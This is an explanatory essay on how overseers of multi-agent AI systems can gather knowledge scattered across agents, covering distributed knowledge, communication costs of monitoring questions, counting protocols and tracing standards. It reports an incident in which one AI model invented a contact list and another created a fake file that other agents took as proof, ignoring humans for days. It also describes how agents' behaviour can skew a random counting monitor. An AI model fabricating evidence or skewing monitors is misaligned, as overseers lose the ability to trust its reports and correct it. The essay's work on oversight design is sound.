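# Overseeing multi-agent systems whose relevant knowledge is spread across many agents

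## What it means for knowledge to be spread across agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that can affect what the others do or know. When the agents divide a task, they also divide the information about it. Each agent works from its own instructions, tool results and the messages it receives, so the facts a supervisor needs may be scattered across many agents. Overseeing the system means combining enough of those facts to tell what the system as a whole is doing while there is still time to correct it.

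Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its software and has given the work to four agents. Agent A manages backups and knows that last night's database backup failed. Agent B prepares the migration, the script that updates the database for the new version, and knows that it deletes a table. Agent C keeps the calendar and knows that the release goes out at 18:00 today. The fourth agent, the orchestrator, assigned the work and knows only that the tests passed. All four also know that the release runs the migration, that last night's backup was supposed to be the only copy of the table, and that the next backup, which will succeed, starts at 22:00. Unless someone intervenes, the company will lose the table's data at 18:00.

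Each of the four logs looks normal. Backups fail now and then, and A's log shows a failure followed by a retry at 22:00. Migrations often delete tables, and the developers asked for this deletion. C's log contains a time of day, and the orchestrator's log lists passed tests. An overseer could read all four logs, judge each one separately, conclude that every agent did its job, and still fail to prevent the loss of the table.

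### Terms, and the size of agent teams

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop, in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent's context is the text currently available to its model. Agents have separate contexts even when they run the same model, so one agent can't use what another has read until it receives that information in a message or file. The overseer is the person or program that must understand the system and can stop or correct it. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents (its subagents) and collects their results. A shared store is any file system, database, code repository or message board that several agents read and write. The global state is the state of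 all the agents and stores at one moment, including any messages in transit.

One person can read everything four agents write, but the teams of 2026 can be far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents over 88 hours to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

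When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they found that firms had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding tools that start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel. They also found that agents working for different employees could interact by accident, through a document, calendar or codebase that both used. Knowledge can therefore end up spread across agents in a company where nobody set out to build a multi-agent system.

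### Three arrangements and where knowledge collects in each

How the agents are connected determines where an overseer should expect to find each piece of knowledge. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes five designs, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent settings by who talks to whom and how the work is divided. For the narrower question of where knowledge collects, three arrangements are enough.

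In an orchestrator with subagents, as in the release example, knowledge collects at the top in condensed form. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back distilled findings, which keeps the orchestrator's context free for the main task but makes the orchestrator a bottleneck. Anthropic gives the example of an automated code review in which a security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that is relevant to an architecture subagent's work. The finding can reach the second subagent only if the orchestrator recognises the connection and passes it on, and several such handoffs often lose critical details or summarise them away. The subagents can't make up for this because, as Reid and colleagues observe, they generally cannot see the full task. The orchestrator's record is the obvious place for an overseer to start, but it isn't enough on its own. "Tests passed" may accurately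 summarise what the subagents reported, but it leaves out the failed backup because nobody asked A about backups.

When agents exchange messages as peers, no agent sits at the top, and knowledge is spread across the contexts of whichever agents sent or received each message. Many of these systems use a message bus, a service to which agents publish events and from which they receive the topics they have subscribed to. A complete record of the bus would show an overseer everything the agents told one another, but not what an agent kept to itself. If A publishes the backup failure under a topic that neither B nor C follows, the message has no effect. Anthropic warns that once an alert sets off a cascade across five agents, working out what happened takes careful logging and correlation, and that a router that drops an event fails silently. There is also some evidence that agents cope worse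 in this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

When peers share a store, knowledge collects there. An agent writes down its findings, and any other agent can read them at once without waiting for a coordinator to pass them on. This is the most convenient arrangement for an overseer, who can read the store too. But the store contains only what the agents chose to write, and errors enter it as easily as facts. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude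 Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

Real systems mix these arrangements. An orchestrator may run the overall job while its workers share a database for one part of it. The overseer then has the orchestrator's summary, which omits detail, and the workers' unsorted notes in the database.

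### Individual, distributed and common knowledge

In the release example, the four agents together have all the information needed to foresee the loss, but none of them can foresee it alone. Computer scientists developed a vocabulary for this in the 1980s to describe networks of ordinary processors. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) starts from two requirements. First, an agent's knowledge may depend only on its own history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since. Second, an agent can know only what is true, so a false conviction counts only as a belief. An agent knows a fact in this sense when its information is enough to establish that fact, whether or not the agent has a mind.

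Knowledge can be defined exactly in terms of the situations the system could be in. An agent cannot tell two situations apart if its view, the information it has, is the same in both. It has individual knowledge of a fact when the fact holds in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. This means that the fact holds in every situation that no member's view rules out.

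Three things can vary in the release example: the backup worked or failed, the migration deletes the table or leaves it alone, and the release comes before or after the 22:00 backup. That makes eight possible situations, and the company loses data in only one of them.

| Contexts taken together | Situations left open, out of 8 | Is the loss certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 8 | No |
| A, B or C alone | 4 | No |
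| Any two of A, B and C | 2 | No |
| A, B and C | 1 | Yes |

The orchestrator can't rule out any of the eight situations, because the tests ran on a practice copy of the database and would have passed in all of them. A can rule out the four situations in which the backup worked, but the data is safe in three of the remaining four. Adding B's information to A's leaves two situations, which differ only in the time of release. Adding C's leaves only the situation in which the table is lost. The loss is therefore distributed knowledge among A, B and C, though none of them knows it individually. An overseer who compared the logs only two at a time would still not be certain of the loss, even after checking every pair.

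Halpern and Moses describe a series of increasingly strong conditions, all stronger than distributed knowledge. The first is that someone in the group knows the fact, the second is that everyone knows it, the third is that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when every one of these statements is true, however many times "everyone knows that" appears. Suppose the overseer writes separately to A, B and C to warn them of the loss, and all three read the message. Everyone now knows about the loss, but A cannot tell whether B has read the warning, so the loss is not yet common knowledge.

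Further messages do not close this gap if any of them might be lost. In the standard example, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Suppose a plan works after some number of delivered messages. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the plan must also work without it. The same reasoning removes the message before that, and eventually all of them, which leaves the generals attacking together without having communicated at all. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that no fact becomes common knowledge through messages when delivery is not guaranteed.

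This is less of an obstacle to most oversight than it sounds. One party with the authority to cancel a release can do so with only individual knowledge. The result matters when a correction works only if several agents change course at the same instant. That is a reason to prefer a single lock on the release over an instruction that three agents must obey at once.

A shared store does not by itself turn distributed knowledge into common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that all the levels of knowledge between the two become equivalent if processors share a common memory and their knowledge rests on its contents. A shared store looks like a common memory, but an agent's knowledge need not rest on what the store contains. A language model works from its context, so a file that an agent could open but hasn't adds nothing to what it knows. A report of the backup failure could sit in a shared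 folder all afternoon without B or C learning of it.

### The overseer's task

Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the change by which a fact that was only distributed knowledge becomes explicit, so that a particular party knows it. Their example is deadlock, where each of several processes waits for another and none can proceed. The information that the system is stuck is spread across the processes, and a detection algorithm brings it together in one place. In oversight, the overseer is the party that must end up knowing, and there is a deadline. In the release example, the facts must reach the overseer, and the overseer must draw the conclusion, in time to call off the release before 18:00.

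How much there is to discover depends on what counts as an agent's view. An agent whose view is its complete history never forgets. If its view is only its current state, it can't distinguish between different pasts that lead to that state. Language-model agents are closer to the second case, since they may lose track of earlier material as their context fills up. Suppose A has handled forty other jobs since the morning, and its context-management software has replaced the early entries with a summary that omits the failed backup. At 17:00, the loss is then no longer distributed knowledge among the agents, though it still follows from their logs. An overseer with good records can therefore know more than all the agents combined.

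### Three reasons for a missing picture

An overseer may miss something that the system as a whole had enough information to show. This can happen because nobody recorded a piece of that information, nobody put the recorded pieces together, or nobody understood the combined record. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

A piece of knowledge goes unrecorded when, for example, the backup error appears in agent A's terminal but the logging software captures only A's final messages. The overseer can't find the error in the logs, but can still ask A about it if A is running and the error is still in its context.

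When each agent writes its own log, the relevant pieces of knowledge ordinarily exist but are not connected. Three decisive lines may be in three files, each using a different name for the same database, with nothing to indicate that they concern the same release. Reid and colleagues call this "distributed multi-agent state" and list it among the risk factors for multi-agent systems in which one organisation controls every agent. An organisation with the right to read every log still has to work out which entries belong together.

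In the third failure, all three lines are in one file, but the reader passes over them among 100,000 others. This failure is the easiest to overlook because the work appears complete. The formal definition of distributed knowledge doesn't help here because, as Halpern and Moses point out, under it a party knows whatever follows from its information, whether or not it has worked that out. The definition also assumes that the party understands how the system works. An overseer who does not know that the release runs the migration can read all three facts without seeing that they are related. Reid and colleagues call this problem "oversight illegibility" when it affects human reviewers. Each agent's log may be readable on its own, but assembling a picture of the whole from them is still a heavy mental burden.

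The same report similarly divides failures to trace a harm to its cause into three kinds. The record may be incomplete or fragmented; it may be complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify; or there may be no decisive step, because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues regard the first two as problems of record-keeping. That seems too hopeful about the second, since a complete record that nobody can interpret needs better analysis, and more logging may make it even harder to interpret. The release example is of the third kind. Agent A reported a failure and queued a retry, B wrote the script it was asked for, and C kept the calendar correctly. An overseer who searches the joined logs for an agent at fault will not find one, and has to work out instead what will happen to the table at 18:00.

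## Deciding what the overseer must know and what it costs to find out

In the release example, joining all four logs would have revealed the threat to the table, but the overseer needed only three facts from them. An overseer who knows which facts matter can ask for only those. The work therefore starts with listing the questions to ask, before anyone chooses logging or monitoring software.

### From a worry to a question about the global state

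An overseer needs a yes-or-no question about the global state, such as "Will the next release delete any table before a working copy of it exists?" Two people with access to every record should reach the same answer. A worry such as "the agents might damage our data" is too vague to check. The condition in the question should also become true while there is still time for a correction. "Has the company lost a table?" is precise, but by the time the answer is yes, nobody can prevent the loss.

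Reid and colleagues likewise separate "What could happen?" from the later step of deciding what to measure. Their list of six ways multi-agent systems fail even when one organisation controls every agent is a good source of worries. One is conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. To address this, an overseer could ask whether at least two agents checked a result before seeing another agent's verdict. Another is that agents act on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or intend. In the release team, the overseer could ask whether B's and C's plans give the same release time.

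### Four kinds of question

Most such questions are of one of four kinds, or combine several of them.

| Kind of question | Example | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does any agent do X? | Has any agent opened the payroll database? | One message from an agent that did |
| Does a total pass a limit? | Have the agents together made more than 10,000 requests? | Rough counts that become more exact near the limit |
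| Do two agents disagree? | Do B and C have the same release plan? | The value in question, or a short fingerprint of each copy |
| Does a combination of facts hold? | Will the release delete a table that has no backup? | One yes or no for each fact, if the overseer knows which facts to ask about |

Finding out whether any agent does X takes the least communication. If an agent opens the payroll database, for example, that agent or the software running it sends the overseer one message, and the other agents send nothing. But a crashed agent also sends nothing. If each of 100 agents also sends a short message every minute to confirm that it is running, the overseer can distinguish crashed agents from those with nothing to report, at a total of 100 extra messages a minute. This is the only one of the four kinds of question that a monitor can answer by judging each agent's record separately.

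Finding a disagreement about a single value, such as the release time, is almost as easy, since each agent can send its value. Comparing long documents is harder. Suppose B and C each hold a copy of a release plan that is *n* bits long. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) prove that if the agents make no random choices, confirming that the copies are identical can take at least *n* bits of communication, as many as sending the whole plan.

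B and C can compare their copies with far less communication by using randomness. They use the same random selection of positions in the plan, and each reports whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The reports always match if the copies are identical, and differ half the time if the copies differ anywhere. After twenty tests, each with a new random selection, the chance of overlooking a difference is about one in a million, however long the plan is. In practice, software compares short fingerprints called hashes. Both methods test only whether the copies are identical, so two agents that describe the same plan in different words will appear to disagree.

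For the combination in the release example, the overseer needs one yes or no from each of A, B and C. That is three bits, or sometimes fewer, because a single "no" decides the answer. When the facts can change, the overseer must also establish that they all held at the same moment, which depends on the order of events across the agents.

The overseer should ask each agent for the facts it knows, not for its estimate of the risk. If the eight situations in the release example are equally likely, A, B and C each put the chance of losing the table at 25%, and the orchestrator puts it at 12.5%. The average is about 22%, although the loss is certain. An alarm set to go off when any agent considers the loss more likely than not would not go off. A careful overseer could still work out the truth from these estimates, because A would have reported 0% if the backup had worked, and B and C would each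 have reported 0% if the fact they knew had ruled out the loss.

Even perfect estimates can leave out the information needed to answer a question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another that knows which one arrived. Each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever connector it has seen. They can settle the question by exchanging the connector types, but not by exchanging their estimates, which are the same whether or not the connectors match. In a larger version of the task that also included capacities and temperatures, a standard formula for combining the estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right.

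### A limit shared by a hundred agents

Suppose 100 agents share a daily limit of 10,000 requests to an outside service. The simplest monitor gives each agent its own alarm and never adds up the total. If each alarm goes off when its agent exceeds 100 requests, the monitor catches every overrun, because 100 agents making at most 100 requests each can't exceed 10,000. But an alarm also goes off when one agent makes 101 requests and the rest are idle, which leaves almost 99% of the limit unused. Raising the alarm level to 200 prevents that false alarm, but then every agent can make 200 requests, for a total of 20,000, without setting off any alarm.

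No other alarm level solves the problem, because changing the level only trades missed overruns for false alarms. An alarm set at *T* requests per agent can go off at a total of *T* + 1, if one agent makes them all, and stay silent at a total of 100*T*, if 100 agents make *T* each.

At the other extreme, every agent reports every request, and the overseer has an exact count at the price of 10,000 messages. Distributed functional monitoring, the study of how to track a quantity that depends on data at many sites, offers something in between. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, allow the overseer some tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, the overseer must raise the alarm by the time the total reaches 10,000, must not raise it at 9,000 or below, and may do either in between. Their protocol makes the agents report more often as the limit approaches:

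1. The overseer works out the slack, which is the number of requests left before the limit, and divides half of it equally among the agents. At the start the slack is 10,000, so each agent's share is 50.
2. Each agent sends a one-bit signal whenever it has made another 50 requests.
3. After 100 signals, from whichever agents, the overseer ends the round. The total is now at least 5,000. It is at most 9,851, because each of the 99 agents that did not send the last signal may have made up to 49 requests that it has not yet reported.
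4. The overseer collects an exact count from every agent. If the total is 9,500 or more, it raises the alarm. Otherwise it calculates the new slack and starts another round. At a total of 6,000, for instance, the slack is 4,000 and each agent's new share is 20.

The protocol is safe because the overseer hands out only half of the slack. During a round, reported requests use at most half of it and unreported requests use less than the other half, so the total can't pass the limit before the next exact count. This assumes that messages arrive instantly. With real agents, the overseer needs a margin for requests made while messages are in transit.

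Each round at least halves the slack, apart from rounding, so five rounds are enough to bring it from 10,000 to below 500. A round takes 400 messages: 100 signals, 100 requests for counts, 100 replies and 100 notices of the new share. The protocol therefore needs at most 2,000 messages, a fifth of the 10,000 needed to report every request. That reduction may not matter for 10,000 short messages, but it grows with the limit. For a limit of a million, full reporting takes a million messages, while the protocol still takes at most 2,000, because the number of rounds depends on the tolerance, not the limit.

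Cormode and colleagues also show that the overseer can skip the exact counts and have the agents halve their shares after each round, which reduces the total to about 1,000 messages. With this version, the number of messages grows in proportion to *k* log(1/ε), where *k* is the number of agents and ε is the tolerance. They prove that no method can do much better without random choices.

If agents signal at random, the number of signals need not depend on the number of agents. After every few requests, each agent sends a signal with a small probability, and the overseer estimates the total from the number of signals it receives. The estimate is occasionally wrong, and the number of signals grows with 1/ε², so the method is mainly useful for very large teams.

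Random methods can also fail if the agents' behaviour depends on what the monitor displays. *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting* (Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer, 2025) describes an attack on a protocol in which each site reports its exact count at random moments and a server adds the expected number of events since that report. The attacker sends events to one site until the server's estimate changes, then moves to the next. The site left behind has just reported and has nothing new, but the server still adds the expected extra events, so after many sites the estimate is far too high. A team of agents could cause the same error unintentionally if each one passed its work on whenever a dashboard showed a jump in the total.

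Protocols without random choices, such as the one with shrinking shares, are immune to this attack. If they are correct for every sequence of events fixed in advance, they are also correct for sequences that react to their output. Cohen and colleagues also give a simple random protocol that withstands the attack. Every event has the same chance of triggering a signal at any site, so an attacker gains no advantage by steering events from one site to another.

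Some totals are much harder to track. Suppose the limit applies to the number of different customers the agents contact. Two agents that write to the same customer should add only one to the total, but their separate counts don't show which customers they have in common. Cormode and colleagues note that an exact answer can require communication proportional to the number of possible customers, and that avoiding this requires both random choices and an approximate answer.

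### When the overseer does not know which facts to ask about

The three-bit answer in the release example depended on knowing which table was at risk. An agent writing a status report doesn't have such knowledge, because the overseer hasn't asked anything yet. Chu and Shen test this difference with one agent that holds a manual of *K* yes-or-no entries and another that knows which error code to look up. If the agent with the manual must speak first, its message needs a number of bits proportional to *K*. If the other agent sends the code first, the code takes log₂ *K* bits and the answer takes one more. For a manual of 64 entries, that is seven bits in all.

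With messages limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), two sizes of the Qwen model answered all 100 cases correctly when the manual's holder received the code first, but only 74 when the holder had to send entries without knowing the code. Compressing the manual removed this difference for up to 64 entries, because the whole manual then fitted into the message. But sending everything leaves more work for the reader. With 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, the bigger Qwen model received the complete manual and still got 3 of 25 cases wrong, until the researchers raised its reasoning limit eightfold. Asking first can also fail, as when a third model, Gemma, did not send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

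Some questions take a lot of communication to answer even if the parties can talk back and forth. Suppose the company has 10,000 tables. A has a list of the tables without a working backup, B has a list of the tables that the migration deletes, and the release comes before the next backup. The question is whether any table is on both lists. This is known as set disjointness, a central problem in communication complexity, the study of how many bits parties must exchange to compute something from their separate data.

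A could send one bit for each table, 10,000 in all. Without random choices, no method does better in the worst case, and *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* gives a short proof. The proof uses only the cases in which B's list contains exactly the tables missing from A's. There is one such case for every list A could hold, so there are 2 to the power of 10,000 cases, and in all of them the right answer is that the lists have nothing in common.

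Suppose two of these cases, one where A's list is *S* and one where it is *T*, produce exactly the same messages. Each agent's messages depend only on its own list and what it has heard so far, so the same exchange would also take place if A held *S* while B held the tables missing from *T*, or if A held *T* while B held the tables missing from *S*. In both mixed cases, the agents would again conclude that the lists have nothing in common. But *S* and *T* differ, so some table is in only one of them, and in one of the mixed cases that table is on both lists, which makes the conclusion wrong. Every original case must therefore produce a different sequence of messages, and telling that many sequences apart takes at least 10,000 bits.

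Randomness helps much less here than it did with the two copies of a plan. The same lecture notes report that the number of bits needed still grows in proportion to the number of possible items, a result from 1992. *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-party, and multiparty settings* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2017) cites the exact figure for long lists and an error rate close to zero, which is about 0.48 bits per possible item. For 10,000 tables that is roughly 4,800 bits. Two status reports of 100 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, can carry at most about 3,300 bits in total even with a perfect code, and ordinary prose carries much less. No short status report can therefore answer every question an overseer might have.

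More agents can make the problem even harder. Suppose 100 agents review 10,000 files, and each skips the files it expects others to cover. The overseer wants to know whether any file went unreviewed. In *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model*, Braverman, Ellen and colleagues (2013) prove that when agents can communicate only through a coordinator, the communication needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of files times the number of agents. The hard case is a file that exactly one agent has reviewed, because the coordinator may have to ask many agents before finding the one that did.

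If the agents write on a board that all of them can read, the amount they must communicate grows only with the number of files times the logarithm of the number of agents. For 100 agents, that is about fifteen times less, ignoring constant factors. In practice, the board could be a shared checklist where the first agent to review a file enters its name, so the overseer only has to look for blank lines.

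These bounds are all for the worst case, and an overseer's actual questions are often much easier. If three backups failed last night, A can name the three tables in 14 bits each, and B can look them up in its own list. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (2007) proves that for lists of *k* items, a number of bits proportional to *k* is enough, however many possible items there are. Unrelated lists also take fairly few bits to compare. Long ones almost certainly overlap, so the overseer can guess that they do, and short ones can be sent in full.

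The hard cases involve long lists that are related to each other. In the standard example, each of two lists contains a quarter of all the items, and the lists share either one item or none. Agents that divide their work to avoid overlap could produce similar lists, so an overseer may face the hard case in practice.

The amount of communication needed also depends on which answer the overseer wants to verify. Once someone has found a table that is on both lists, naming it takes 14 bits, and A and B can each check the claim against their own list. Proving that no table is on both lists can take as many bits as there are tables. An overseer can therefore require every alarm to name a specific item that others can check. A one-line all-clear can't contain comparable evidence, so an overseer who accepts one has to trust the sender.

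### Writing the list of questions

Since the cost depends so heavily on the question, the overseer should write the questions down before choosing any tools.

1. List the outcomes to prevent, with the last moment at which someone could still prevent each one. In the release example, this is the loss of the table, and the deadline is 18:00.
2. For each outcome, describe a condition of the global state that would be true before that moment. If two people with all the records could disagree about whether it holds, make it more precise.
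3. Break the condition down into the four kinds of question. "Will this release delete this table before a backup exists?" is a combination of three known facts. The same question about any table at all is a search for an item that two lists have in common, and may cost far more.
4. Write down which agent, tool or store holds each fact, and whether the fact will still be there when the overseer needs it. Agent A's context might no longer contain the failed backup by 17:00.
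5. Decide how much error is acceptable: how far off a total may be, how late an alarm may come, and how many false alarms a day someone can investigate.
6. Estimate the number and size of the messages, and the work of reading them. If the cost is too high, narrow the question or change the system. Routing all requests through one gateway replaces a hundred separate counts with a single counter. A rule that no release may delete a table without a fresh backup lets the release software check each table when it matters.
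7. Keep the original records for questions that nobody has thought of yet. A summary written before an incident may leave out the one fact that investigators will need, especially if it seemed too minor to mention at the time.

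## Recording events so that separate logs can be joined

An overseer who has all four logs from the release example must still work out which entries belong together. This can be difficult because the agents may use different names for the same database and their machines' clocks may show different times. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 2000s, when a single request to a website could pass through hundreds of programs. They solved much of it with distributed tracing, which gives each request an identifier that every program working on the request writes in its log.

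### Identifiers that travel with the work

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to join logs from separate machines. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, and even experienced engineers often guessed wrong about which service had made it slow. Dapper attaches identifiers to the records so that those from the same request can be linked. Google could have inferred the links statistically from the timing of messages, which requires no changes to the programs but needs more data and is less precise.

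The basic record is a span, which describes one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call in a multi-agent system. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of its parent (the span that caused it), and a trace identifier shared by every span that resulted from the same original request. A program can gather spans from any number of logs, select those with the same trace identifier, and use the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree, which engineers call a trace.

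The method works only if the identifiers are passed along with the work, a practice called context propagation. "Context" here means the identifiers, not the text that a model can see. Google put the necessary code into the libraries that its programs already used to call each other, so developers didn't have to remember to add it. When a program postponed a task, the library stored the identifiers with the task and restored them when the task ran. Out of thousands of applications, only 73 required developers to pass on any identifiers by hand.

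Programs from different companies also need a common format. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a header, a line of text that accompanies each web request:

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first `00` is the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, the 16 after that identify the sender's span, and the final `01` means that the sender may have recorded its part of the trace. When the orchestrator assigns a task to A, the header works as follows:

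1. The orchestrator's software starts a span with a new trace identifier and puts both identifiers in the header of its message to A.
2. A's software starts its own span, copies the trace identifier and enters the orchestrator's span as the parent.
3. When A calls a tool or another agent, its software sends the same trace identifier but replaces the orchestrator's span identifier with A's.
4. Each agent writes its spans to its own log, and a collector copies them all to one place.

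### The release example as a tree

Suppose a developer asked the orchestrator at 16:00 yesterday to prepare the release. With the span identifiers shortened to two digits, the joined records form this tree:

```
01  Orchestrator: prepare the release (yesterday, 16:00)
├── 02  A: arrange a backup
│   └── 03  A: copy the database (yesterday, 22:00; failed)
│       └── 04  A: queue a retry for 22:00 today
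├── 05  B: prepare the migration
│   └── 06  B: save a script that deletes the table
├── 07  C: book the release for 18:00 today
├── 08  Orchestrator: run the tests (today, 11:00; passed)
└── 09  Orchestrator: approve the release (today, 11:30)
        links: 06, 08
```

Span 03's parent is span 02, whose parent is span 01, so the failed backup belongs to this release even if the word "release" appears nowhere in A's log. The overseer can tell this without matching names or times.

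Span 09 has several causes, because the orchestrator approved the release on the basis of both the script and the test results. A tree can't show this, because each span can have only one parent. Sigelman and colleagues describe a similar problem in Dapper. When a program combined work for several requests into one operation, such as a single disk write, only one of the requests appeared responsible. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common tracing formats and libraries, addresses this with links. A span can link to any number of other spans, in the same trace or a different one. The orchestrator's software could add a link for each file and result that the orchestrator opened before approving the release.

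Span 09 has no link to a backup because the orchestrator never looked at one. A program could catch this by checking that every approval linked to a script that deletes a table is also linked to a successful backup. The check would fail at 11:30, leaving six and a half hours to call off the release.

The tree shows only part of the order of events. A request leaves its sender before it reaches the receiver, and Google's tools used this to correct for clocks that disagreed. But the tree does not show whether B saved the script before C booked the release, since neither caused the other. Ordering events on separate branches requires other methods, such as logical clocks.

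### What agent software records in late 2026

The tree above is unusually helpful because its labels contain the three decisive facts. Ordinary tracing software might not record them.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard records for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* add one for each call to a model. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.41 of the conventions distinguishes between invoking an agent on a remote service and running one locally. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, lists further conventions for token counts and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The conventions also include a conversation identifier, which the monitoring company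 Honeycomb uses to group each conversation's traces.

With these records, an overseer can see which agent invoked which, what tools and models they used, and how long each step took. But the conventions still have the status "Development", so the names and fields can change. TrueFoundry reported that the conventions' new repository had no official release as of August 2026. OpenTelemetry also says older libraries should not switch to newer conventions by default, so two agents in one team may record the same thing under different names.

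The course page *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* explains that the text of prompts and replies is recorded only if operators choose to record it. A default trace of the release might therefore show that B called a model and saved a file, but not that the file deletes a table. An overseer who has already written a list of questions can fill this gap with little work by adding three labelled values to the spans: the backup's status, the tables the script deletes and the release time. Google similarly labelled every request to its Bigtable database with the name of the table, which let its tools work out which jobs depended on which tables.

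Research on agent logging has similar gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 approaches to producing logs. Most of the 16 record individual agents' model calls and tool calls, but they record interactions between agents less consistently. Joining the records from both ends of an exchange requires information that identifies the participants and connects the two ends. Logs also often omit reasoning and permissions, because software can observe inputs and outputs directly but needs extra information to record why an agent acted or what allowed it to. For example, a detailed log may show that B wrote a deletion script but not who authorised the deletion.

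*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring system for multi-agent applications, defines seven types of event so that the same logger can work with different agent frameworks. These are the start and end of the application, the start and end of each agent's task, model calls, tool calls and errors. The records of an agent's start and finish can include its private memory and the context it shares with other agents, which most tracing tools have no standard place for. However, none of the seven events is a message between agents, and none of the listed fields links an event to its cause, so the log is a list in order of time rather than a tree showing which event caused which. Such a list is manageable for the test applications, most of which had three to five agents, but much less so for hundreds of agents working in parallel.

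Traces also reveal little about an agent's current state, because tracing software normally sends a span only when an operation is complete. An agent that has been stuck in one operation for two hours may look the same as an idle one. A missing span can also mean that the agent has crashed or that the software discarded the record to save space. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents report their status separately. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat to confirm that it is running, and a server marks it as unreachable if the heartbeats stop. The server can also identify agents that are running but no longer making progress.

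ASP divides an agent's status into five independent parts: its lifecycle, its health, its task, its turn to speak in a conversation, and any restrictions that a supervisor has placed on it. An agent can be online, short of computing quota and waiting for approval at the same time. If a safety program or an operator places an agent in quarantine, that status overrides the agent's own report, and the history records who set it. Agents number their events, so a gap in the numbers shows that an event was lost. The protocol carries no prompts or replies, which protects privacy but limits what an overseer can learn. In the release example, it could show that A's backup task failed, but not that the migration deletes the table. As of October 2026, ASP is a version 0.1 proposal, not an adopted standard.

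### The cost in time, storage and privacy

Sigelman and colleagues found that creating and closing a tracing span took about 0.2 microseconds, and that each stored span averaged 426 bytes. When Google traced every request in a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3% and the cluster could handle about 1.5% fewer requests. When it traced one request in 16, any effect was within the measurement error. An agent's model call commonly takes seconds, so the same amount of tracing would hardly be noticeable. Solomon and colleagues report that LumiMAS's anomaly detection takes 0.057 seconds on average, but they give no figure for its logging.

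Text takes up most of the space in agent logs. Suppose 1,000 agents make 200 model calls each, and every call adds about 1,000 tokens to an agent's context. The 200,000 spans take up about 85 megabytes at Dapper's 426 bytes each. Saving the full context with every call takes about 80 gigabytes at four bytes per token, because the average context is about 100,000 tokens long and each copy repeats nearly all of the one before. Saving only the text that each call adds takes 0.8 gigabytes.

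Stored text is also a privacy risk, since it can contain customer records or passwords. Dapper recorded the names of the functions that programs called but not the data they sent, because the engineers who investigated slow requests had no right to see that data. An overseer of agents usually needs some of the text, so one solution is to keep it in a separate store with stricter access and an earlier deletion date, and to put only a reference to it in the span.

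### Deciding which traces to keep

Google limited its costs by sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of the records. It matters who makes the choice. Suppose a request passes through a chain of three agents, and each agent independently keeps 10% of its records. The chance that all three keep their part of the same request is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is one decision for the whole trace instead, 10% of the traces survive complete. For 1,000 requests, the expected results are:

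| Who decides | Complete traces | Fragments | Nothing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 1 | 270 | 729 |
| One decision per trace | 100 | 0 | 900 |

Both methods store the same number of records, but when agents decide separately what to store, almost all of those records belong to incomplete traces. With ten agents in the chain, only one trace in ten billion would be stored in full.

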